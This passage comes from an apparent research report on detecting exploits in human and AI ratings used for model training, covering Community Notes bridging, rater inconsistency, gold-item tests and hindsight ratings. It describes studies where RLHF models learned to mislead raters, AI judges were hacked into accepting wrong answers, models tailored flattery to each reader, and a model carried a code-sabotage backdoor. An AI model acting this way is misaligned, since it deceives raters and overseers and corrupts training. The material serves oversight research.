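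The same adjustment can hide an exploit. If most of the outputs flatter group 1, its members will look generally lenient, and the model will absorb their error into αⱼ. The analyst needs some outputs on which neither group has a reason to err, and can't identify them from the ratings alone.

Testing many outputs also produces false alarms, about 50 per 1,000 at the usual 5% level. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) applies the method to families of AI models answering benchmark questions and requires a difference to replicate. It counts a question as stable only if its group difference is among the largest 20% in both halves of the data. If the halves are independent, only 4% of questions would qualify by chance.

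Researchers can also test whether a rater's strictness depends on what is being rated. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this for nine AI models using 5,990 social media comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, whose scale comes from the ratings of 11,143 people. They estimated how far each model's strictness departed from its usual level for comments targeting each of 14 groups. Of these 126 estimates, 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine models were more inclined than usual to rate comments about Muslims as hateful, and most were less inclined to do so for comments about gay people.

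The method can also detect raters who interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating or rewording the task won't reveal the difference. Comparing matched groups can show that a criterion works differently for them, but finding out why takes further work, such as interviewing the raters.

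### How ratings vary with identity

Which groups to compare is an empirical question, and recent studies give reason not to rely on broad demographic labels. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026), which studies annotators' racial identity in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, warns that its coding of that identity is only a coarse proxy for social position. The coding doesn't show whether an annotator belongs to the group a particular comment attacks, and a test of flattery or insult would need that information.

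Beck and colleagues found that raters' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic traits did, so a developer who balances a panel by age, sex and ethnicity could still recruit too few people who are sceptical of AI. Some demographic differences remained after statistical adjustment. For example, raters aged 35 to 54 were more accurate than those under 35.

Older studies find identity effects in judgments of offensive speech. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) found that African American and LGBTQ raters' ratings differed in several cases from those of raters who did not share those identities. Some models trained on labels from these specialised pools outperformed models trained on larger sets of labels from randomly assigned annotators. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that people of different ages and personalities used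 the items of a hate speech questionnaire differently. According to the paper, this pattern does not directly show how people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

The effect size is clearer for politics. In a survey of 15,935 Twitter users, *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) found that nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans considered a set of fact-checking notes helpful. This gap of about 30 points remained even though an algorithm had selected the notes for broad appeal.

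### How Community Notes looks for agreement across viewpoints

That algorithm belongs to Community Notes, the fact-checking system of X, formerly Twitter. Users write short notes under posts they consider misleading, other users rate the notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. This is called bridging. It needs no information about anyone's identity, because it infers viewpoints from the pattern of ratings. Wojcik and colleagues predict the rating that user u gives to note n as

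r̂ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The global mean μ measures how generous raters are overall, and the rater term iᵤ measures how generous this rater is. The viewpoint product fᵤ × fₙ is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note term iₙ is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for these terms, and it alone determines whether the note appears.

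The model learns all these numbers by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values:

Σ(r − r̂)² + 0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The penalty is five times heavier on the mean, rater and note terms than on the viewpoint factors, so ratings are attributed to viewpoint wherever possible. A note gets a high note term only if raters with varied viewpoints approve it. The note counts as helpful if its term is 0.40 or above, and unhelpful if it is −0.08 or below. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same penalties and thresholds with X's open-source code.

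We can apply the formula to the two example answers with group 1 at viewpoint +1, group 2 at −1, μ at 0.5, and no rater terms or penalties. Answer A must then satisfy 0.85 = 0.5 + i + f and 0.45 = 0.5 + i − f, which gives a note term of 0.15 and a viewpoint factor of 0.20. If group 1 supplied 90% of the ratings, raw approval of the essay would rise to 81%, but its note term would still be 0.15. Answer B gets a note term of 0.29 and a viewpoint factor of 0.01. Bridging marks down the essay, an exploit that appeals to one side, but it fails on the faulty program, which it ranks well above the essay.

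Wojcik and colleagues evaluated the system with survey experiments that showed a random subset of people a note under a misleading post. In the December 2021 wave, notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a supermajority vote (at least 84% of ratings "helpful"). But the researchers also used that wave to choose the algorithm, which may have inflated its result. In the April 2022 wave, which they used only for evaluation, the reduction was 26%. That wave also included notes that scored below the publication threshold, which may explain part of the drop. It had no supermajority comparison, so the advantage over simple voting remains uncertain. In a separate experiment on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

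These figures measure persuasion. A false but convincing note would also reduce agreement with a post, so the survey is more direct evidence that the notes persuade readers than that they are true.

Bridging can also miss disagreement that isn't political. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million public ratings with two viewpoint factors instead of one. The first separated left from right. They interpret the second, which was largely independent of politics, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little political division, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second factor and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second factor didn't raise the notes' estimated helpfulness, so some may just be worse notes. Still, when used to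 find exploits, a panel balanced by politics could miss an error common to everyone who trusts, or distrusts, the same institutions.

After a first round of scoring, the original system drops raters whose early ratings match the provisional labels less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar filter for authors, this removed about half of the raters. The filter is meant to exclude careless users, but someone who keeps spotting errors that most people miss would also fail it. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes another pressure to conform, since raters who marked a note helpful may receive negative feedback if the system later classes it as unhelpful. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite simulations in which small organised groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

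### Separating values from error

A gap between two groups' ratings is not necessarily an error. The groups may agree on every fact in an essay and still disagree about whether it is fair, because they care about different things. If a developer treats every gap as an exploit, training will push outputs towards whatever offends nobody.

One reply is that the two cases respond differently to information. Show both groups the fact that refutes the output. If group 1 approved Answer A because it believed the statistic, its approval should fall and the gap should close. If the groups differ in values, the gap should stay open. To test this, a researcher could randomly give half of each group the essay alone and the other half the essay with a correction stating that the statistic's source does not exist. Invented results with 100 raters in each cell might look like this:

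| | Group 1 approves | Group 2 approves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay alone | 85% | 45% | 40 points |
| Essay with correction | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

The gap has narrowed by 30 points (standard error 9), which is good evidence that the false statistic produced much of it. The remaining 10 points (standard error 7) could come from differences in values, disbelief in the correction, or chance.

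The evidence partly supports the reply. Wojcik and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how much the notes reduced agreement with misleading posts, even though the parties differed considerably in how helpful they found the notes. So people who dislike a correction may still learn from it. But corrections this strong would not close a gap between groups. If a note made each group 26% less likely to approve Answer A, approval would fall from 85% to 63% in one group and from 45% to 33% in the other, leaving a gap of 30 points. If the false statistic had caused the whole original gap, a researcher would be wrong to attribute those 30 points to a difference in values.

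An open gap is even harder to interpret if group 1 distrusts the source of the correction. The group will then keep both its belief and its approval, and its factual error will look like a value. A closing gap can also mislead. If the correction makes nearly everyone reject the essay for dishonesty, the gap will close regardless of its cause. A third version of the essay without the statistic would help, because a gap that is just as wide in that version can't come from the statistic.

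The researcher should also ask raters about the fact separately from the overall rating. In the Twitter survey, the correlation between agreeing with a post's claim and calling the post accurate was 0.45 among people who saw no note and 0.29 among those who did. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a specific claim is false but still call the post accurate because they feel it expresses a larger truth. Similarly, a rater might stop believing the statistic in Answer A but still approve of the essay for its politics, in which case the remaining approval may well reflect the rater's values.

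A more basic limit of the reply is that somebody must already have the refuting fact. The test can show that an error caused a gap, but it can't find the error. In practice, the developer uses the gap to decide which essay to fact-check, then looks for the error there. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) assembled suitable material for studying the test itself, a set of 121 claims about COVID-19. People hold strong and opposed beliefs on this subject, and experts have checked the claims against scientific papers.

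### Ratings without a settled opinion

Both explanations of a gap assume that raters have a view to express. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many don't. They draw on a long line of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about. In PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of AI conversations, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

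One analysis of PRISM covered 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange differently by at least 15 points. It classified 57% as showing no underlying opinion, because the content gave no basis for one, and another 32% as showing an opinion put together on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. These shares come from a small sample and apply only to inconsistent ratings. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of 281 comparisons between equivalent requests.

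Guessing can shrink a real gap between groups or create a false one. If 30% of each group answers at random, a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 28. If only one group guesses, a gap can appear even when both groups hold the same opinion. Suppose that in both groups 85% of the people with a view approve an output, but 40% of group 2 have no view and guess. Group 2's approval is then 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 50% = 71%, which is 14 points below group 1's.

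Researchers can measure some of this instability by giving each rater a few items twice. Screening by personal traits is no substitute, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of who was inconsistent. In PluriHarms, discarding inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, because the consistent raters judged requests as more harmful. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings may be mechanical, since someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

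A rater may also find more than one verdict reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that making such raters pick one answer loses information that no later analysis of those picks can recover. Suppose that in each of two groups, 40% of people think only "approve" is right, 30% think only "reject" is right, and 30% would accept either. If the people who would accept either pick "approve" 80% of the time in group 1 and 20% of the time in group 2, approval is 64% in group 1 and 46% in group 2. The 18-point gap comes from how people choose when they accept both answers, and it disappears if the researcher asks them to mark every answer they find reasonable.

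Across 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that an AI judge selected using forced choices could perform up to 30% worse than the one their own method selected. Their result is about choosing judges rather than comparing groups, but forced choices lose the same information in both cases.

An "I don't know" option helps only if people use it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated this response, even though the advice was usually wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes what appears to be the same research, in which "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% of responses and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. Raters who consult an AI assistant while they work may therefore appear to have settled opinions when they are only repeating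 the assistant's answer.

### Exploits that please every group

Adding more groups of raters exposes Answer B, or the specialists' mistake in Answer D, only if one of the groups doesn't share the error. Grouping raters by politics is a poor choice for program code. Comparing beginners with engineers who run large systems is more likely to expose an error there.

The comparison can also miss flattery when an AI system knows its reader, because the system can write a different flattering version for each group and get high ratings from both. Jones and colleagues found that flattering the person was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. To detect tailored flattery, the developer has to show each group the version written for the other.

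Training can make the problem worse. If a developer rewards outputs for approval across groups, training discourages exploits that appeal to only one group but not those that appeal to every group. The comparison then finds fewer gaps over time, whether or not the outputs improve.

### Recruitment, sample size and privacy

Judging by Beck and colleagues' figures, surveying raters' attitudes before recruiting them roughly doubles the payment per rater, excluding platform fees and bonuses. They paid 3,187 people £0.75 each for the attitude survey and £1.95 for each completed rating task, but only 1,230 of those surveyed (39%) came back for the task. The survey therefore cost £1.94 for each person who returned.

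Raters from rare groups cost much more to recruit. If a group makes up 2% of the pool and 39% of those surveyed return to rate, a developer who wants 100 members must survey about 12,800 people, which costs about £9,600 before any rating begins.

Smaller gaps require larger samples. A gap as wide as Answer A's is visible with a few dozen people in each group, but an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% approval requires about 290 in each. With only 50 members of a minority group, the smallest gap a study could reliably detect is about 18 points, however large the other group is. A developer can pool ratings of many outputs that share a suspect feature, such as flattering statistics, to test the feature but not any single output.

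Community Notes has the same problem with small language communities. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.68%, which suggests that the rate was low because Greek notes had too few raters, not because they were worse.

Comparing groups also requires sensitive information about the raters, such as their politics, religion, ethnicity or sexuality. In a small group, two or three such facts may be enough to identify someone. Inferring viewpoints from ratings avoids asking raters about them, but it still produces a political profile. Andreou and Sirivianos placed 1.07 million raters on their two axes using only data that X publishes.

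### AI models playing different people

Prompting one AI model to answer as a conservative, a nurse or a sceptic would remove most of these costs and the privacy problem, but it probably would not change the rater in the relevant sense. A persona changes only the instructions given to the same model, so it is closer to an invariance test than to a new group of people. When Kohli reworded the instructions of nine AI judges, the effective number of judges barely changed. If the model has learned a false claim, it may approve that claim under every persona.

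Existing differences between AI models don't cover the human range either. In the study by Sachdeva and Boudol, all nine models marked comments as hateful more readily than the median human rater did. On some questions, the models agreed well with each other even though they used the response scale in ways that made little sense. Neither study gave a model a persona, so both provide only indirect evidence.

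A developer could test personas by having them rate outputs that real members of the groups have already rated. The personas would have to reproduce the gap between the groups' ratings on each output, including on subjects that the developer did not use to design the prompts. Matching each group's average approval would not be enough, because a stereotype can do that and still miss the outputs on which the real groups disagree. If the personas passed, they could serve as a cheap first screen, and the developer could recruit real people to rate the outputs on which the personas disagree. The developer would still need another way to check the outputs on which the personas agree.

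## Testing raters on tasks with known answers

Comparing groups of raters can miss the fault in Answer B, the program that fails on large inputs. But whether the program works is a matter of fact, so a developer who knows the correct output for a large input can grade the raters' judgments. Raters judge tasks like this one, called gold items, without seeing the answer key.

To find out whether training has produced exploits, a developer keeps some gold items out of the training data. The system answers them before training and again afterwards. Raters judge both sets of answers in the usual way, without knowing which version wrote which, and the developer compares their verdicts with the answer key. If approval has risen but correctness hasn't, the system has become better at winning approval but not at the task.

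### What to compare

Let C be the share of answers that are correct, T the share of correct answers that raters approve, and F the share of wrong answers that they approve, which is the false positive rate. Then

Approval = C × T + (1 − C) × F

Suppose that before training, 50% of answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones (the false positive rate), so they approve 60% overall. If training raises correctness to 75% and changes nothing else, approval rises to 70%. If training leaves correctness alone and raises the false positive rate to 60%, approval also rises to 70%. The developer can't tell these cases apart without the answer key. The approval rate for correct answers matters too, since a rater who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero.

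The false positive rate can also rise without any wrong answer becoming more convincing. Suppose raters approve 20% of wrong answers with obvious errors and 60% of those with subtle errors, and the two kinds are equally common. The overall rate is 40%. If training removes all the obvious errors, the rate rises to 60%. Correctness also rises in this case, so the worrying combination is a rising false positive rate with flat correctness. Comparing the two versions only on tasks that both got wrong also helps.

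### How RLHF changed people's verdicts

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran this test with people as raters. Some tasks came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model picked one of two possible answers and argued for it. The answer key came from three to five people who answered without a time limit. The other tasks were programming problems from the APPS benchmark, where a program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

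The models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion parameters each, were small even at the time. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned to imitate people's judgments of answers to such questions, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for them. In a pilot, people checked a program with only 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in APPS.

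Thirty-five freelancers worked on the questions, and 10 students with Python experience worked on the programs. The freelancers had 3 minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own test inputs. The researchers paid raters more for correct verdicts and had already dismissed applicants who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

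| Source of the training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, while approval rose by 9.4 points. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

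Less effort doesn't explain the errors. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the output had changed. The trained model contradicted itself less often when it argued for a wrong answer, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 32.6% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.1% for the original model's program. The rater spotted the fault in the original model's program by reading it, but approved the trained model's program after it passed all three of the rater's tests. Answer B works in the same way.

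As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

They also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. In earlier work, a probe had separated flawed from sound programs almost perfectly (99.3%, where 50% is chance) in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the RLHF model, a similar probe did little better than chance. This may be because deliberate sabotage leaves a distinct internal trace, whereas a model that has learned to do whatever raters reward has no separate state for misleading them.

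### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it cut each passage to about 480 tokens during question-answering training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the resulting examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given no passage at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was.

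The critics then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the cut passages.

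Chandna and colleagues corrected only the setup with the general reward model and did not repeat the human ratings. For the programming task, they found that the experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. In a forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programs. In a reply on the same page, Wen and colleagues argue that truncation is common where computing power is limited. They also say that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters with no time to check it.

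The criticism considerably weakens the study as evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people, but it weakens the case for gold items less. The raters had the passages and still approved more wrong answers after training, and it took an answer key to reveal this. A developer who made the same mistakes in the training code and watched only the approval figures would have concluded that training was going well.

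### AI judges against an answer key

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), the raters are AI judges. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The reward was a judge's confidence that the final answer was correct, and the judge saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. Wang tried twelve combinations of model and judge and measured accuracy on 200 problems kept out of training. These are five of the combinations, before training and after 150 steps:

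| Judge | Model trained | Answers the judge accepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.61 |

Acceptance rose in all eleven combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 0.04 across all twelve combinations. In the third row, the judge's false positive rate rose from about 27% to 86%. Most of the wrong answers it came to accept were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. Even the 7B judge accepted a solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

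Accuracy might have stayed flat only because the training was too short to teach the models anything. To check, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward and tested the resulting models on 500 problems. The larger model gained 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of progress under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller model's gain of 2.2 points could have been chance, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge isn't evidence against that judge. Its collapse under the weakest judges is still evidence against them, because nothing similar happened when the answer key supplied the reward.

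Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 combinations in these experiments, but this was a misleading sign of progress. In the four that Wang checked, accuracy rose mostly because the model's random samples had moved closer to the answer it already gave most often. A developer should therefore test on separate problems and generate the answers the same way before and after training.

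The study covers one kind of task, with two to four training runs per combination. The judges had at most 8 billion parameters and gave their verdicts without reasoning first. Wang omitted the usual penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, which may have made exploitation easier. Wang also added the accuracy analysis after most of the runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did the computations and wrote the paper under Wang's direction, and Wang reports checking all the figures.

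Much stronger judges can fail in a similar way. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small programming tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. The search ran for twelve rounds of eight programs without training, and the two best-scoring programs served as the starting point for the next round. Half of the score came from the judge and half from tests visible to the search. One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests. The winning program merged the range 1–2 with the range 3–4, which do not touch. The judge cited the line that caused this error as a reason for a perfect score. Two of the four tasks showed no gap between scores and hidden test results, because the programs were correct from the first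 round.

### How many gold items the test needs

The number of wrong answers needed from each version of the system, to compare false positive rates p₁ and p₂ with average p, is about

n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 40% to 50%, n is about 390.

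Only wrong answers count towards this number, so the test gets more expensive as the system improves. A system that is right half the time must attempt about 780 tasks before training and 780 after. One that is right 90% of the time must attempt 3,900 each time. Even the smaller test requires 1,560 ratings, which would take 78 hours at 3 minutes each. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one. At those rates, the ratings would cost between $2,340 and $4,680.

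Their own study compared about 100 wrong answers from each model in each setup. With one rating per answer, that is enough to reliably detect a rise of about 20 points, and they found rises of 18 to 24 points. They would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%.

Collecting ratings of more answers helps more than collecting more ratings of the same answers. Suppose ten people rate each of 39 wrong answers, which gives 390 ratings, and the correlation between two people's errors on an answer is 0.3. By the formula for the effective number of raters, the ten ratings of each answer are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent ratings, so all 390 are equivalent to about 105.

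Even if raters approve none of n wrong answers, their true false positive rate could be as high as about 3/n. This bound comes from setting the chance of no approvals, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for p, the false positive rate. So raters who reject all of 100 wrong answers may still have a false positive rate of 3%. That rate matters when a developer selects the best of many candidates. If 100 wrong candidates each had an independent 3% chance of approval, the chance that raters would approve at least one is 95%.

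### Testing the answer key

An answer key can mark wrong answers as correct or correct answers as wrong. The second error makes raters who approve those answers look worse than they are. Wang's marking program sometimes took the last number in a solution as the final answer, so it misread solutions that mentioned another number after the answer. In a sample of 300 answers that the program had marked wrong and the judges had accepted, 17 (5.7%) were correct. Twelve of these came from a single combination of model and judge, where they made up 24% of the answers sampled. The key's average error rate can therefore understate the errors affecting a particular comparison.

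A key that accepts wrong answers hides exploits. To check for this, Gozel wrote 16 deliberately broken programs and ran them against the hidden tests, which caught 15. The program they missed changed the order of the user's original list, and the only test meant to catch this used a list that was already in order. Gozel also found a gap in the tests for one task and fixed it before running the experiment.

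Gozel looked for tests that were too strict by tracing each test to a sentence in the task description. Two tests checked for something the description didn't require, and she noticed them only after the experiment had finished. She then rescored every stored program without them. The number of programs that had fooled the judge stayed the same, but in one run the average score on the hidden tests fell from 0.68 to 0.52, because the wrong programs had all passed one of the unjustified tests.

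The number of hidden tests is a poor measure of their quality. Gozel calls a hidden test reachable if at least one known wrong program passes every visible test but fails that one. Twelve of her 13 hidden tests were reachable. An answer key for essays or advice would need a similar trial on answers with known errors, and experts would usually have to write the key.

Because writing a key takes work, a developer may prefer to have the judge solve each task first and then accept only answers that match its own. In Gozel's experiment, this reduced the number of programs that fooled the judge on the range-merging task from 90 and 93 to zero in both runs. The judge's own solution to that task was correct. On a task about reading written durations, the judge's solution was wrong, and the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In this case the judge's solution contains the error that the developer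 wants to find, so it can't serve as an outside standard. A key written by people has the same weakness for Answer D if its writers learned the specialists' mistake.

### Hidden test items in airports and forensic laboratories

Two professions have used hidden gold items for years. At many airports, the X-ray machine sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener learns at once whether they caught it, and the airport records their hit rate. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain that under EU rules many airports retrain screeners whose hit rate is too low, and those screeners must pass a test before they return to work.

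At the airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the test images. But 51 screeners who examined a sample of 600 images rated 34% as containing a visual flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items added to loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items added to bags. A screener who learns to look for clumsy editing can score well on the test and still miss a real weapon.

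Adding test images also changes how screeners work. Because real threats are so rare, screeners tend to stop expecting them and miss more of them. The test images counteract this. Raters of AI outputs may likewise become more careful if they know that some items have an answer key. That would improve their ratings, but the measured false positive rate would then apply only to ratings collected under the same conditions.

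Forensic laboratories provide evidence on how much it matters to disguise a test. Most of their tests are open, meaning that analysts know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that this may inflate measured accuracy, because analysts can behave differently in a test than in casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1977 study in which laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on disguised samples than on samples they knew were tests.

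Hundl and colleagues ran a programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center that disguised tests as real casework. A separate quality department invented suspects, addresses and offences, packed the evidence as the police would and arranged for real officers to request the analysis. Staff members registered their fingerprints in the local database under false names. Between 2015 and 2018 the department submitted 973 samples, of which the laboratory completed 901, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests. Tests can therefore be concealed, but this takes far more effort than adding a maths problem to a queue of essays.

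### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Most rated outputs have no answer key, so a developer who relies on gold items assumes that raters' errors on checkable tasks predict their errors elsewhere. This is plausible because a rater who trusts confident prose or has no time to look up a source has the same weakness whether or not an answer key exists. For this reason, Wen and colleagues expect their findings to extend to open-ended questions, though they did not test this.

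A rater's reliability can vary a lot even between similar tasks. Gozel had the judges try to solve each programming task themselves three times. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the range-merging task once, while the smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it every time. As a judge on that task, Haiku was fooled by only 4 of 96 programs, compared with the 90 and 93 that fooled Opus. But neither model solved the duration task in any attempt. Three attempts per task is very few, but if a judge looks safe on one small Python problem and not on the next, there is little reason to trust it on political essays. Human raters vary in the same way. In a study by Beck and colleagues, they caught most altered digits in emissions tables but missed most breaches of the reporting rules.

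Raters who recognise gold items may take more care over them, and AI judges may have seen the answers to a public benchmark in their training data. In both cases the measured false positive rate will understate the rate on ordinary work. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares proficiency tests to calibration checks on an instrument, where passing does not guarantee accurate measurements in the field but failing undermines any claim to accuracy. Similarly, if raters approve many wrong answers to checkable questions, the developer has good reason to distrust their other verdicts, but a good score on the gold items is weaker evidence in their favour.

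Exploits are hardest to find when they occur only on tasks whose answers nobody can check. Suppose a developer rewards correct answers in maths and programming, where a program can verify them, and rewards rater approval on everything else. Training would then favour whatever pleases raters on tasks such as essay writing. Scores on gold items drawn from maths and programming would improve steadily while the essays got worse.

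Some exploits of this kind have no counterpart in checkable tasks. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%. On political questions, RLHF also raised the use of weasel words, such as "some experts say", by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. A rater's tolerance for vagueness would hardly show up on maths problems, where a vague answer is wrong, but a vague answer to a political question may contain no false claim to check against an answer key.

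A developer can narrow the gap by choosing gold items that resemble the ordinary work. For example, an essay on a disputed policy may contain a verifiable statistic, so the developer can check whether raters approve essays in which that statistic is false. This would directly test the weakness behind Answer A. The developer can also test the assumption by leaving out one subject at a time and trying to predict the raters' errors on it from their errors on the others. If the predictions fail for checkable subjects, they are unlikely to hold for an uncheckable one.

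No one can write an answer key for Answer C, the shopping advice, by the time the rater reads it, because whether the product meets the buyer's need depends on what happens after the purchase.

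## Checking ratings against what happens later

The buyer in Answer C rates the shopping advice before using the product, so the rating is partly a prediction that following the advice will turn out well. The buyer bases much of that prediction on the advice itself. If a chatbot wrongly promises that a product will meet the buyer's need, the buyer becomes more hopeful and gives a higher rating, even though the product is no better. A developer can remove this reward for false promises by asking for a hindsight rating, which the buyer gives after seeing how the purchase turned out.

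### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the difference formally. Suppose someone has just finished talking to an AI system. Let EU(s) be the utility they can expect if the world is in state s, given what they will do next. Let b(s) be the probability they now assign to that state. Then

Foresight value = Σ b(s) × EU(s)

Hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s)

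where P(s) is the probability according to a world model, a model that predicts what will happen. The conversation can change b but must not change P.

For example, a shopper needs an 8K television and is about to buy a set that has a 10% chance of being 8K. The purchase is worth 1 if the set is 8K and −1 if it isn't. If the chatbot has made the shopper 95% sure that it is, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. A more confident sales pitch would raise the foresight value toward 1 but leave the hindsight value at −0.80.

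### Training advisers on immediate and hindsight ratings

Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each scenario, the adviser saw a table with the prices and eight features of three options. The customer had one firm requirement and had to ask the adviser about the features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and rated the service. Under immediate feedback, it gave its rating right after the conversation. Under hindsight feedback, it first learned the outcome of its choice, such as whether the product met the requirement.

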